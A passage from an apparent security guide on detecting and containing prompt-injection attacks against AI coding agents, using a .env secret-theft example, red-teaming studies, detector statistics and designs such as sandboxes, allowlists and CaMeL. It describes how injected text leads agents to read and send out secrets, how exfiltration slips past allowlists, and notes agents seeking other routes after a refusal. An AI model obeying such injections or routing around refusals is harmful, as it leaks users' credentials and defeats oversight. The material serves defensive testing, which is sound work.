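Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* describes records that would be useful after the .env attack. If the programmer used Claude Code on a laptop while signed in to the company's Enterprise account, the transcript would normally include the question, the text of the documentation page, the contents of .env and the request to send them out. New sessions usually appear within minutes, so the company could run its own detection rules on them, but probably too late to stop the theft.

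By default, Anthropic cuts each piece of text in the transcript's tool results to 10,000 bytes, so an injection hidden further down a long page would be missing. Customers can request up to about a megabyte, but the transcript always replaces PDFs, images and web search results with short placeholders, so an injection in any of these would not appear.

Anthropic also leaves the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the model's thinking out of the transcript, so an investigator couldn't use it to find an injection in a tool's description. A system like NeuroTaint would have less data than it did in the tests. But Anthropic does not mask passwords, so the transcript of the .env attack would contain the secrets.

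The transcript shows what passed between the program and the model, but not what happened on the laptop. It also lacks device details such as the path of the project folder, which Claude Code can export through OpenTelemetry. A company that wants to match the agent's actions to EDR records may therefore need both the transcript and the OpenTelemetry data.

Anthropic's monitoring coverage leaves out Claude Code sessions that run on Anthropic's cloud, use an API key or go through another company's cloud platform. API customers without an Enterprise plan get only a feed of administrative activity, according to Anthropic's *Compliance API*. Anthropic said in March 2026 that this feed does not log interactions with the model.

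Companies should turn these records on before employees start using Claude. Anthropic warns that it captures sessions on employees' machines only while the Compliance API is on, and that missed sessions can't be recovered.

Anthropic also lets companies intervene earlier through "inference hooks", which send each prompt covered by a company's policy to the company's own security server. The server can reject the prompt before the model processes it. A company should test whether the hooks also send tool responses, because the user's prompt in the .env attack is harmless.

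#### Microsoft

Microsoft's audit records list the files and emails that Copilot used and show when it searched the web through Bing or when a policy blocked access to a file. An unexpected web search in a session that used confidential files would be worth investigating. The earlier gaps in Copilot's log are a reason to test these fields too.

For an extra charge, Microsoft also keeps records of employees' use of other companies' AI products for 180 days. It can collect these records through DLP checks in the browser or on the network. Those checks might capture an employee's question to Deep Research, but not the request that OpenAI's servers then send to an attacker.

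#### What the customer still can't see

When an agent runs entirely in a provider's cloud, the customer usually has no independent record to compare with the provider's log. On a laptop, EDR provides that record. But the customer has no sensors on OpenAI's servers, for example, so it is unlikely to find out about a web request that OpenAI does not log.

A company can ask the provider whether it records every outside address its agents contact, how long it keeps those records, and whether it would tell customers about suspicious requests. The company also has no right to the provider's records of employees' personal accounts. If an employee connects a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, the mail service's list of access grants may be the only sign.

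## Red-teaming the application and its security tools

A company can look for gaps in its defences by red-teaming, in which authorised people or programs attack its systems. Most published red-teaming of agents tests the model by planting an injection and counting how often the agent obeys it. To test the security tools too, testers have to check after every run whether each tool recorded the event, alerted anyone, blocked the action, or kept enough information to explain the cause.

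The two tests can have different results for the same run. If an injection makes the agent read .env but the agent then refuses to send the contents, the model has arguably passed. The EDR product should still have recorded the read, and the log should show which page prompted it.

An agent's refusal can also leave the security tools untested. In the ACE scenario closest to the .env attack, the agent declined every time, so the detectors had no theft to detect. Testers can add runs in which a script makes the tool calls a hijacked agent would make. The script should work through the agent's usual program, or the hooks won't run and EDR will record a different process tree. These runs show how the tools would respond if a better injection got past the model.

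Han (2026), in *Agent Security Evaluation Benchmark*, proposes tests that cover more than refusals, including tracing outputs back to inputs and checking that an agent's operations match the user's intent. The document is an Internet-Draft, which has no official status as a standard.

### Private data leaked through setup instructions

In *You Told Me to Do It*, Kao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested an attack very similar to the .env example. They collected 500 README files, which contain a software project's setup instructions, and added text telling an agent to send a private file to an outside server. They also kept a harmless version of each README. The main target was Anthropic's computer-use agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025. For each experiment, they drew 200 files at random, repeated this three times and averaged the results.

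An attack counted as successful only if the private file reached the researchers' server. In the most effective set-up, 85% of attacks succeeded. The position of the injected text in the README made little difference. The agent refused much more often when the instruction involved sending an email, perhaps because it treated email as riskier than other ways of moving a file.

Kao and colleagues also tested four other models in a simulation, with 150 runs each. They counted an attack as successful if the model called a function that would have leaked data, which happened in 46% to 79% of runs, depending on the model. These figures are not comparable with the 85%, because no data had to leave the machine. All the models are fairly old, so the rates may not apply to the agents that companies use now.

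One agent, OpenDevin, found the private file and issued the command to send it, but its sandbox blocked outgoing connections. Kao and colleagues call this "a capability gap, not a security gap", because the model had obeyed the injection. That is a fair judgement of the model, but a company testing its whole system should record the sandbox as a security control that worked.

The harmless READMEs were most useful for testing detectors. Some came from LLM Guard, Protect AI's set of text scanners, and others were language models asked in one line whether the file was safe:

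| Detector | Harmless files flagged | Files with an injection flagged | Files linking to an injection flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM Guard's injection scanner | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| LLM Guard's personal-data scanner | 90% | 100% | 90% |
| GPT-4o | 0% | 90% | 30% |
| OpenAI o3 | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The injection scanner flagged 30% of attacks and the same share of harmless files, so its alerts gave no information about which files were malicious. A test without harmless files would not have shown this.

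GPT-4o and o3 caught 90% of injections in the README itself without flagging a harmless file, so Kao and colleagues seem too pessimistic in concluding that no detector they tested was reliable without too many false alarms. Both models did much worse when the injection was in a linked file, possibly because they judged the README without reading what it linked to. A company should therefore test whether its detector also runs when the agent follows a link.

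People did no better than the weakest detectors. None of 15 participants identified the injected text as suspicious, although they were asked to review the files for clarity, with no mention of security.

### Running the test safely

da Silva, Messias and colleagues, in *Método Reprodutível para Avaliar a Resiliência de Agentes LLM*, describe a test that puts no real secret at risk. They asked an agent to summarise a public tender notice, whose attachment contained an injection telling it to find a secret and include it in the summary. The secret was a fake in a temporary home folder, which they created afresh for each trial. The agent had no outside channel, so a "leak" meant only that the fake secret appeared in its answer.

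This design works well for testing a model, but DLP and network tools need an outgoing connection to inspect. To test them, the company can add a receiving server that it owns, as Kao and colleagues did. The test machine should have the company's normal security software and no real data.

The fake secrets used in a test must resemble real ones closely enough for the tools to detect them. Purview ignores card numbers reserved for testing, so a tester who planted one would record a miss even though the product was working correctly. Testers should make up secrets in the formats the company uses and add them to its exact-match table if it has one. The address the secrets are sent to should be an ordinary one that is not on the company's approved list.

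Each attack also needs a harmless counterpart. For the .env attack, this could be a documentation page that tells the agent to read .env and send one key to the service that issued it. The counterpart contains similar commands and causes similar activity, so a tool that flags both has not distinguished the attack from normal work. Even very capable models flag some harmless content. In *BrowseSafe++* (2026), a test of detectors on web pages, GPT-6 Astra flagged 13.8% to 15.1% of harmless pages, depending on how the researchers presented the page.

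#### Deciding what counts as a leak

Testers often detect leaks by searching the agent's output for a marker, but this can produce false positives. In *第二週回顧*, a blog post on testing a sample application, Eric (2026) describes a run in which the model refused the injection but quoted the attacker's marker in its refusal. A simple search would have counted this as a successful attack.

Da Silva and colleagues avoid this problem by keeping the fake secret out of the injected text, so the agent can repeat it only if it has found the file. Their search would still miss a secret that the agent encoded or described, so testers should also check the tool calls and the receiving server.

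#### Repeating each run

One run per injection is not enough. Da Silva and colleagues wrote ten versions of their injection and ran each one 30 times on each of three Claude models, or 900 trials in total. Haiku 4.5 leaked the secret in 42.0% of its trials, Sonnet 4.5 in 61.7%, and Opus 4.8 in none.

One version of the injection made Sonnet leak in 73% of trials, so a tester who ran it once would have had about a 27% chance of concluding that Sonnet was safe against it. Changing only how the injection presented its request cut Haiku's leak rate from 97% to 13%.

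Opus accessed the secret file in 22 of its 300 trials but never revealed the contents. These 22 trials would be valuable in a test of the security tools, because EDR and activity monitoring should have recorded the file access.

### Expected results for the .env attack and three variants

The table shows what each tool seems likely to do in four tests, based on how the tools work. A company should replace these expectations with its own results.

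| Test | Antivirus | EDR | DLP | Injection detector | Activity monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original .env attack | No alert | Records the read and the connection, probably without an alert | Blocks the transfer if it can read the traffic and recognise the secrets | Flags the documentation page | Flags the new address |
| The same attack with the injected text reworded | No alert | As in the original | As in the original | May miss the page | As in the original |
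| The same attack with the secrets encoded | No alert | As in the original, perhaps with an extra program | Probably misses the secrets | Flags the page | Flags the new address |
| An injection that makes the agent delete project files | No alert | Records the deletions, probably without an alert | No alert | Flags the page | Raises an alert only if it compares the deletions with the task |

*Every entry is an expectation for the company to test.*

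Even a plain text file can carry an injection (Microsoft, 2025), so antivirus has little to detect in any of these tests. If it raises an alert, the tester should check whether it only matched a well-known phrase.

Each variant is meant to change only one thing, so that a different result has a clear cause. *Measuring Indirect Prompt Injection in AI Agents* (Salbego, 2026), an article based on a study of 14 models, recommends isolating variables in this way and using adaptive attacks. The encoded-secrets test is harder to isolate because the injection has to ask for the encoding, which changes the text that the injection detector reads. A scripted run avoids this because the tester can encode the data without changing the page.

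Once the company knows the effect of each change, it can test the changes together. If an attacker both rewords the injection and asks for deletion instead of theft, only a monitor that compares actions with the user's request is likely to raise an alert, and many companies don't have such a monitor.

### Finding out what an EDR product did

The EDR column may be the hardest to fill in correctly. In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) attacked a laboratory network of eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender XDR, a commercial product that includes EDR. They used NodeZero, an automated penetration-testing program sold by their employer, Horizon3.ai. They did not test prompt injection, but the problems they encountered would affect an injection test in the same way.

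A rule against credential theft fired 55 times while NodeZero made 370 attempts to steal credentials, but Prinos and Brush found that routine Windows activity had set off most of those alerts. The 15% detection rate implied by the counts is therefore too high. To measure detection accurately, a tester has to match each alert to a particular action by the attacker.

For certain rules, Defender also logs a program only once an hour and gives the time of the first event, so a timely block can be missing from the log or have too early a timestamp. Prinos and Brush compared Defender's records with NodeZero's own. Of 15 attacker actions that were stopped at the last step, two had no matching block in Defender's log. The sample is small, but it shows why testers should keep their own record of what they did and when.

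Earlier runs can also distort later ones. Alerts from the first attacks made Defender treat the machines as high-risk, so its automatic response stopped later attacks almost immediately and the tests produced very little data. Between runs, Prinos and Brush had to clear the alerts, release isolated machines and reset the risk scores, and one setting could only be reset by hand.

None of the EDR and DLP studies discussed so far measured how a commercial product responds to a hijacked agent, so a company can't use them to fill in the table.

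### How much a clean result proves

Suppose the injection detector catches every attack in 60 tests. Its true miss rate could still be well above zero. If it misses a share *p* of attacks, the probability of *n* independent tests with no misses is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

The 95% upper bound is the miss rate *p* at which a clean result has a 5% probability. At any higher miss rate, a clean result would be less likely. Solving for *p* gives approximately 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

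| Independent tests with no misses | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

A detector that catches all 60 attacks in a test could still miss one attack in 20. If it misses one of the 60, the upper bound on its miss rate rises to about 8%.

Some researchers use the Wilson interval, which is slightly more cautious. *DefenseComposer* (2026), a paper on combining defences, uses it to give an upper bound of 8.8% for 40 clean runs, compared with 7.5% from 3/*n*. The difference rarely matters in practice.

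The same bound applies to false alarms. A detector that flags none of 60 harmless twins could still have a false positive rate of 5%, which is 500 times the one in 10,000 that a busy company needs. The twins can expose a bad detector, but to measure a low false positive rate, the company has to run the detector in audit mode on a large amount of ordinary work.

#### When tests are not independent

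The bound assumes that the tests are independent. If a detector always responds to the same text in the same way, running six injections ten times each gives 60 results but is closer to six independent tests than to 60.

Collecting more attacks doesn't necessarily fix this, because a large collection may contain many versions of the same attack. *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living*, by the cloud company Lambda, analyses a contest with 1,433 winning attacks and reports that many used the same few forms of persuasion in different settings. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training agents on more attacks left them easier to hijack.

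Da Silva and colleagues' result for Opus has this weakness. They give a 95% upper bound of 1.3% on the leak rate, based on 300 trials without a leak, but those trials used only ten injections. Three of the ten never caused a leak in any model, so 90 of the trials were probably too easy to resist. Opus also wrote the injections, and the researchers acknowledge that it may be poor at finding its own weaknesses.

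### Attackers who adapt

Even if the tests are independent, the 3/*n* bound applies only to attacks drawn from the same population as the tests. An adaptive attacker looks for an attack outside that population and needs to find only one.

If a detector misses 5% of attacks at random, an attacker who makes 20 independent attempts has a 64% chance of getting at least one past it. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better still. Nasr and colleagues used this approach to get past most of the defences they tested.

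A success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. *AutoPI* (2026), which presents a program for adaptive red-teaming, reports the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeds as the number of permitted attempts grows. Different ways of counting also help explain why published rates differ so much. Gray Swan's *Your AI agent can be compromised* covers a contest with more than 272,000 attempts to hijack an agent without the user noticing. It reports success rates per attempt, and at least one attack succeeded against every model. Cohen and Segal (2026), in *ENT-IPI Bench*, count scenarios instead and find that every frontier model they tested failed in most of the 147 scenarios. The two tests also used different tasks, and Cohen and Segal's employer, Alice, sells AI safety services, so the gap isn't only due to counting.

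To test against attackers who adapt, the company can give its testers a fixed number of attempts per scenario, such as 100, and let them learn from the result of each one. They should record how many attempts they needed before the agent did harm without any tool raising an alert. *BrowseSafe++* describes one search method, which defines success in advance, starts with an injection already found on a page, and revises it repeatedly. The method sometimes returns to the original and the best earlier versions so that it doesn't use every attempt on small changes to one idea.

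Red-teaming should continue past the first attempt so that the attacker has a chance to adapt. *Adaptive Adversaries*, by Jain, Hartmann and Li, describes a test in which the attacker changes approach between rounds. When only the first round was scored, attacks succeeded 0% to 1% of the time, but that figure doesn't cover the rounds in which the attacker could adapt.

The testers should also adapt their attacks to the company's own agent. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) includes results from Shade, Gray Swan's attack program, on 85 recorded agent sessions. It warns against direct comparisons between models because Shade was trained against Claude models. An agent with a different model could look safer only because Shade had less training against that model.

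### Injections aimed at the security tools

Some security tools use language models to read files and logs, so an attacker may try to hijack them too. Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the company found scripts on its platform with hidden instructions meant to manipulate its AI-based detection.

Emerging Evaluations Project's *The blind sentinel* tests a similar attack on software that summarises security logs for analysts. The researchers put a prompt injection in a network log and ran five open models under nine conditions. The attack succeeded in 362 of 2,250 runs, or 16.1%.

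Prompt injection could undermine the results for activity monitoring if a language model summarises the logs. A model summarising the log of the .env attack reads the same hidden instruction that hijacked the coding agent. Testers should include injections written for the summariser and compare its summary with the original log. A summary that leaves out the theft counts as a miss, even if the log is complete.

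### When to repeat the tests

An injection that failed against the old model may work against a new one, so the company should rerun the attacks and their harmless twins whenever the model changes. A new tool can bring in text from a new source, and a new permission can let an old injection do more damage, so both need new test cases. A new detector version or a changed threshold can affect both misses and false alarms.

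A company should also repeat its tests on a schedule, perhaps every few months, because some changes come without notice. Prinos and Brush counted 111 automatic blocks by Defender in one test and 991 in another two days later, although they had not changed its configuration. Some of the increase may have come from alerts left over from earlier runs, but Defender had also begun to log kinds of blocks that had not appeared before.

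Keeping some attacks the same across tests makes the results comparable. If a fixed attack fails in March but gets through in June, the system has probably changed. Small differences can still be due to chance. *DefenseComposer* notes that in a set of 40 runs, a single different outcome moves the rate by 2.5 percentage points.

A fixed set of attacks becomes a less useful measure of safety over time, since developers may block those attacks but not similar ones. NIST, the US standards institute, concluded from its own experiments that tests of agent hijacking need to be adaptive. Each round of testing should therefore repeat the old attacks for comparison and set aside a number of attempts for finding new ones.

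## Limits that hold when detection fails

A company should expect some injections to get past its detectors, and one is enough to steal the contents of .env. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) calls a 99% detection rate "a failing grade" in application security because attackers look for the remaining 1%.

A correct alert can also come too late. The .env attack needs only three tool calls, so the agent can send out the secrets within seconds of reading the page. An analyst who reads the alert an hour later can change the passwords but can't undo what the attacker has already done with them.

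David C therefore advises developers to rely more on safeguards outside the model that apply the same rules whatever the model has read. To judge the risk, developers should ask what an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools. For a coding agent with the programmer's permissions, that is almost anything the programmer could do.

### Privileges that drop when the agent reads

David C recommends a rule from an online exchange between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes information from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. For example, a model that reads strangers' emails should not have tools the company wouldn't give to strangers. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) similarly proposes that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to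 trigger any harmful action.

Under this rule, the coding agent would lose access to .env as soon as it fetched the documentation page. It would also have to lose its outside connections, because it might have read .env earlier in the session and still have the secrets in its context window. Taken literally, the rule would also stop the agent from editing the project, since the page's author has no right to edit it. A company will probably have to settle for narrower limits.

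### No access to the secret

An agent can't leak a password it never receives. The programmer could keep only test passwords in .env, or the company could stop the agent from opening the file.

A block has to cover every way of opening the file. Claude Code has a sandbox for shell commands, but according to Anthropic's documentation, sandboxed commands can read credential files by default. If the company adds a sandbox rule against reading .env, Claude's built-in file reader can still open it, because that tool follows separate permission rules.

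On Linux, Claude Code can instead "mask" a secret to avoid blocking legitimate work. A shell command receives a placeholder, and a proxy outside the sandbox inserts the real value only in requests to approved addresses. If the software can't find the secret in the file, by default it leaves the file unmasked. A hijacked agent could also use a masked key at the approved service, for example to delete records, without learning the key.

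*SecureClaw* (Ma and Schmid, 2026) extends this idea to other data. An agent that has to forward an invoice receives a reference number and a short summary, and a separate program retrieves the invoice and sends it. Ma and Schmid argue that once a hijacked agent has the raw data, later checks can't undo the exposure, because the agent can encode the data and send it through another channel. The summary still reveals some information, and the protection depends on the company classifying its sensitive data correctly.

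### No connection to unapproved addresses

*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends blocking all of an agent's network connections except the ones it needs, such as the connection to its model. This limit would stop the .env attack at the last step, even if the agent had already read the secrets.

An allowlist approves a destination but not what the agent does there. Anthropic warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can let data out. EchoLeak got past an allowlist through an approved Microsoft service that fetched outside addresses. Claude Code's proxy allows or blocks a connection based on the host name the program supplies and doesn't decrypt the traffic by default, so a program may be able to reach a server that isn't on the list.

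It is hard to let an agent read the web without also letting it send data out, because each page request includes the page's address, which can contain stolen data. ShadowLeak sent data out this way. A strict list of allowed sites avoids this, but the programmer then has to request access to each new documentation site.

### A sandbox around the agent

A sandbox enforces file and network limits on programs while they run, whatever led the model to run them. It would have helped against the setup command in the 0DIN demonstration, because Claude Code's sandbox applies the same limits to any program that a sandboxed command starts.

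But this sandbox is off by default and needs a Linux layer to work on Windows. MCP servers and Claude's file tools run outside it. If the sandbox can't start, Claude Code runs commands without it unless someone has changed the default. A company can put the whole agent in a container or virtual machine instead, though Anthropic notes that any sandbox with outbound connections can still leak data the agent can read.

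Strict limits also make agents less useful. *Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on 89 tasks, first without restrictions and then with a network allowlist, a mostly read-only file system and no administrator rights. Under the restrictions, every agent's completion rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost per task rose by 16% to 167%. Grok 4.5 had the smallest fall in completion rate but the largest rise in cost. Seven tasks were impossible under the restrictions, so part of the loss came from the rules themselves, not from how the agents coped with them.

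### Human approval

An agent can also ask the user before it does anything risky. In the .env attack, the agent would ask before contacting an unfamiliar address, and the programmer could refuse.

Users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Most of those prompts are probably harmless, so Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, replacing one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

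Anthropic used these results to justify replacing most prompts with an automatic classifier, so it had an interest in the outcome. The testers also weren't working on their own projects and may have been less careful than usual. But *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) supports the same conclusion. User review contributed to 105 of the 290 reports it studied. In 80, the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

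Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same dangerous commands, many more than the testers did. But it is another form of detection, and it missed about one command in nine.

Approval prompts are likely to work better when they are rare. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* reports that sandboxing cut prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests stronger warnings for actions that are hard to reverse. It also notes that agents look for another route after a refusal, so a programmer who refuses a suspicious upload should probably end the session too.

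The action that runs may also differ from the one the user approved, as *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) mentions. SecureClaw prevents this by tying each approval to one exact request, so changing the recipient afterwards cancels the approval.

### Separate models for reading and acting

In 2023, Willison proposed splitting an assistant into two models. A privileged model plans the work and uses tools but never reads untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model that has no tools. Ordinary software stores the quarantined model's results, and the privileged model refers to them by name without reading them.

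For a coding agent, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest having the quarantined model turn documentation into a strictly formatted list of functions, with names of at most 30 characters. This format would probably keep out the hidden text in the .env attack. But the agent would also lose the explanations and examples, which the programmer may have asked about.

The CV example suits this approach better. A separate quarantined model can read each CV and fill in fixed fields such as years of experience. A candidate could still trick the model into exaggerating their own experience, but could not affect anyone else's score.

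Separation alone does not protect the values the quarantined model returns. Suppose a user asks an assistant to send Bob a document, and Bob's address is in meeting notes. An injection in the notes can make the quarantined model return an attacker's address instead. The assistant then follows the correct plan but sends the document to the attacker.

### CaMeL: fixing the plan and checking the values

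Debenedetti and colleagues, from Google and ETH Zurich, designed CaMeL in 2025 to solve this problem. Willison explains it with a request to find Bob's address in the user's last email and send Bob a reminder about a meeting:

1. The privileged model reads the request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program gets the email, extracts the address and sends the reminder.
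2. A special interpreter runs the program and keeps track of where each value came from. It treats the email as untrusted.
3. The quarantined model extracts the address. Because the address came from the email, the interpreter treats it as untrusted too.
4. Before the reminder goes out, the interpreter checks the user's policy. If the address is on a trusted list, it sends the message. If not, it can ask the user.

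An injection in the email can't add a step to the program. It can change the address, but a policy check runs before the message is sent. CaMeL's interpreter handles every value itself, so it can track which text influenced an action as it runs, whereas NeuroTaint has to estimate this afterwards.

In the .env attack, the programmer only asked a question. The program would fetch the documentation page, have the quarantined model find the answer, and display it. No step reads .env, and the hidden text can't add a step that does, though it could make the answer wrong. If the programmer had asked the agent to put the project online, the program might need .env, and a policy would have to specify where the secrets could go.

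Someone has to write and maintain those policies, which makes Willison nervous despite his two decades of work in application security. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) adds that CaMeL trusts the user's initial prompt, so an injection the user pastes into that prompt could still change the plan.

Planning before reading is also difficult when each step depends on the last result. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer. The agents' plans averaged about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five calls and four branches on AgentDojo. An injection can't add a branch to the plan, but it may be able to influence which branch the agent takes.

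#### The cost in completed tasks

In the original 2025 tests on AgentDojo, CaMeL had a task completion rate several percentage points lower than an unprotected agent's and used 2.8 times as many tokens, according to Davidovich and colleagues' summary.

*ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) tries to reduce this limitation by letting the agent choose its steps as it works. A separate model first turns the user's request into a list of permitted actions, including details such as the recipient of a payment. Ordinary software then checks each tool call against the list. If the user asked to pay BillPay $100, an injection can't redirect the payment to someone else, even though the agent is allowed to use the payment tool. When the agent needs an action that isn't on the list, another model decides whether to allow it, so some of the protection still depends on a model's judgement.

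The table shows results on AgentDojo from two 2026 papers, with the figure for the unprotected agent first:

| System | Agent's model | Tasks completed without attacks | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFence | Qwen3-max | 66.3% → 64.3% | 21.2% → 0% |
| CaMeL, in the ToolFence tests | Qwen3-max | 66.3% → 43.1% | 21.2% → 0% |
| SecureClaw | GPT-4o mini | 70.1% → 60.8% | 31.5% → 0.6% |

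ToolFence's designers ran the comparison with CaMeL, but CaMeL's large loss there fits other evidence that the size of the loss depends on the model. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for groups of agents. CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across five models, and by a smaller but still substantial 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

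Peters-Gill and colleagues also found that protecting each agent with CaMeL did not fully protect the group. In one test, a coordinating agent put text from a database into its message to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message as its user's instructions, so an injection in the database made the second agent email job applicants' details to an outsider. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data separately. Attacks succeeded in 12.9% of runs without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL.

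GPT-5.5 resisted every attack in that test even without CaMeL, so the attacks may have been too weak to show how the system would do against an adaptive attacker. The better evidence for multi-CaMeL is its design, which prevents untrusted text from entering another agent's instructions. The test included no policies on where data could go, so a wrong address like the one in Bob's case could still have got through.

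### Why good limits don't replace detection

If fixed limits can reduce successful attacks to zero in a test, a company might wonder why it should also pay for detectors and analysts.

An attacker can still misuse actions the limits allow. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a user who asks an assistant to email today's schedule to their boss. Even if the plan and recipient are fixed, an injection in a calendar entry can change the email's contents. ToolFence also did much worse on attacks that develop over many legitimate-looking steps. With Qwen3-max, 29.4% of these attacks succeeded against ToolFence, compared with 76.3% without protection.

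People also set permissions badly. Anthropic found that 49.5% of active command-line users had written their own rules allowing shell commands. Many of these rules allowed any Python or JavaScript program, which is almost as broad as allowing everything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. A sensible rule can become wrong when the task changes, as *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes. The Copilot fault of January 2026 shows that software can also fail to enforce a correct rule.

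Detection can reduce the damage when permissions are too broad. In a test that Anthropic commissioned, 19.0% of injections succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with full access, compared with 5.8% when an automatic reviewer checked its actions. The testers had developed the attacks against a different model, so an attacker who targeted the reviewer might do better.

Limits can also make detection more useful, because a blocked action can reveal an attack before it does harm. But ordinary work also causes blocks. At Gusto, a payroll company that uses Anthropic's classifier, about 10% of sessions included a blocked action.

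A company should first put fixed limits on actions that the agent rarely needs and that would be hard to undo, such as sending passwords to a new address. A coding agent has to edit code and read documentation to be useful, so the company can't limit those actions in the same way and needs detectors and logs to find misuse of them.
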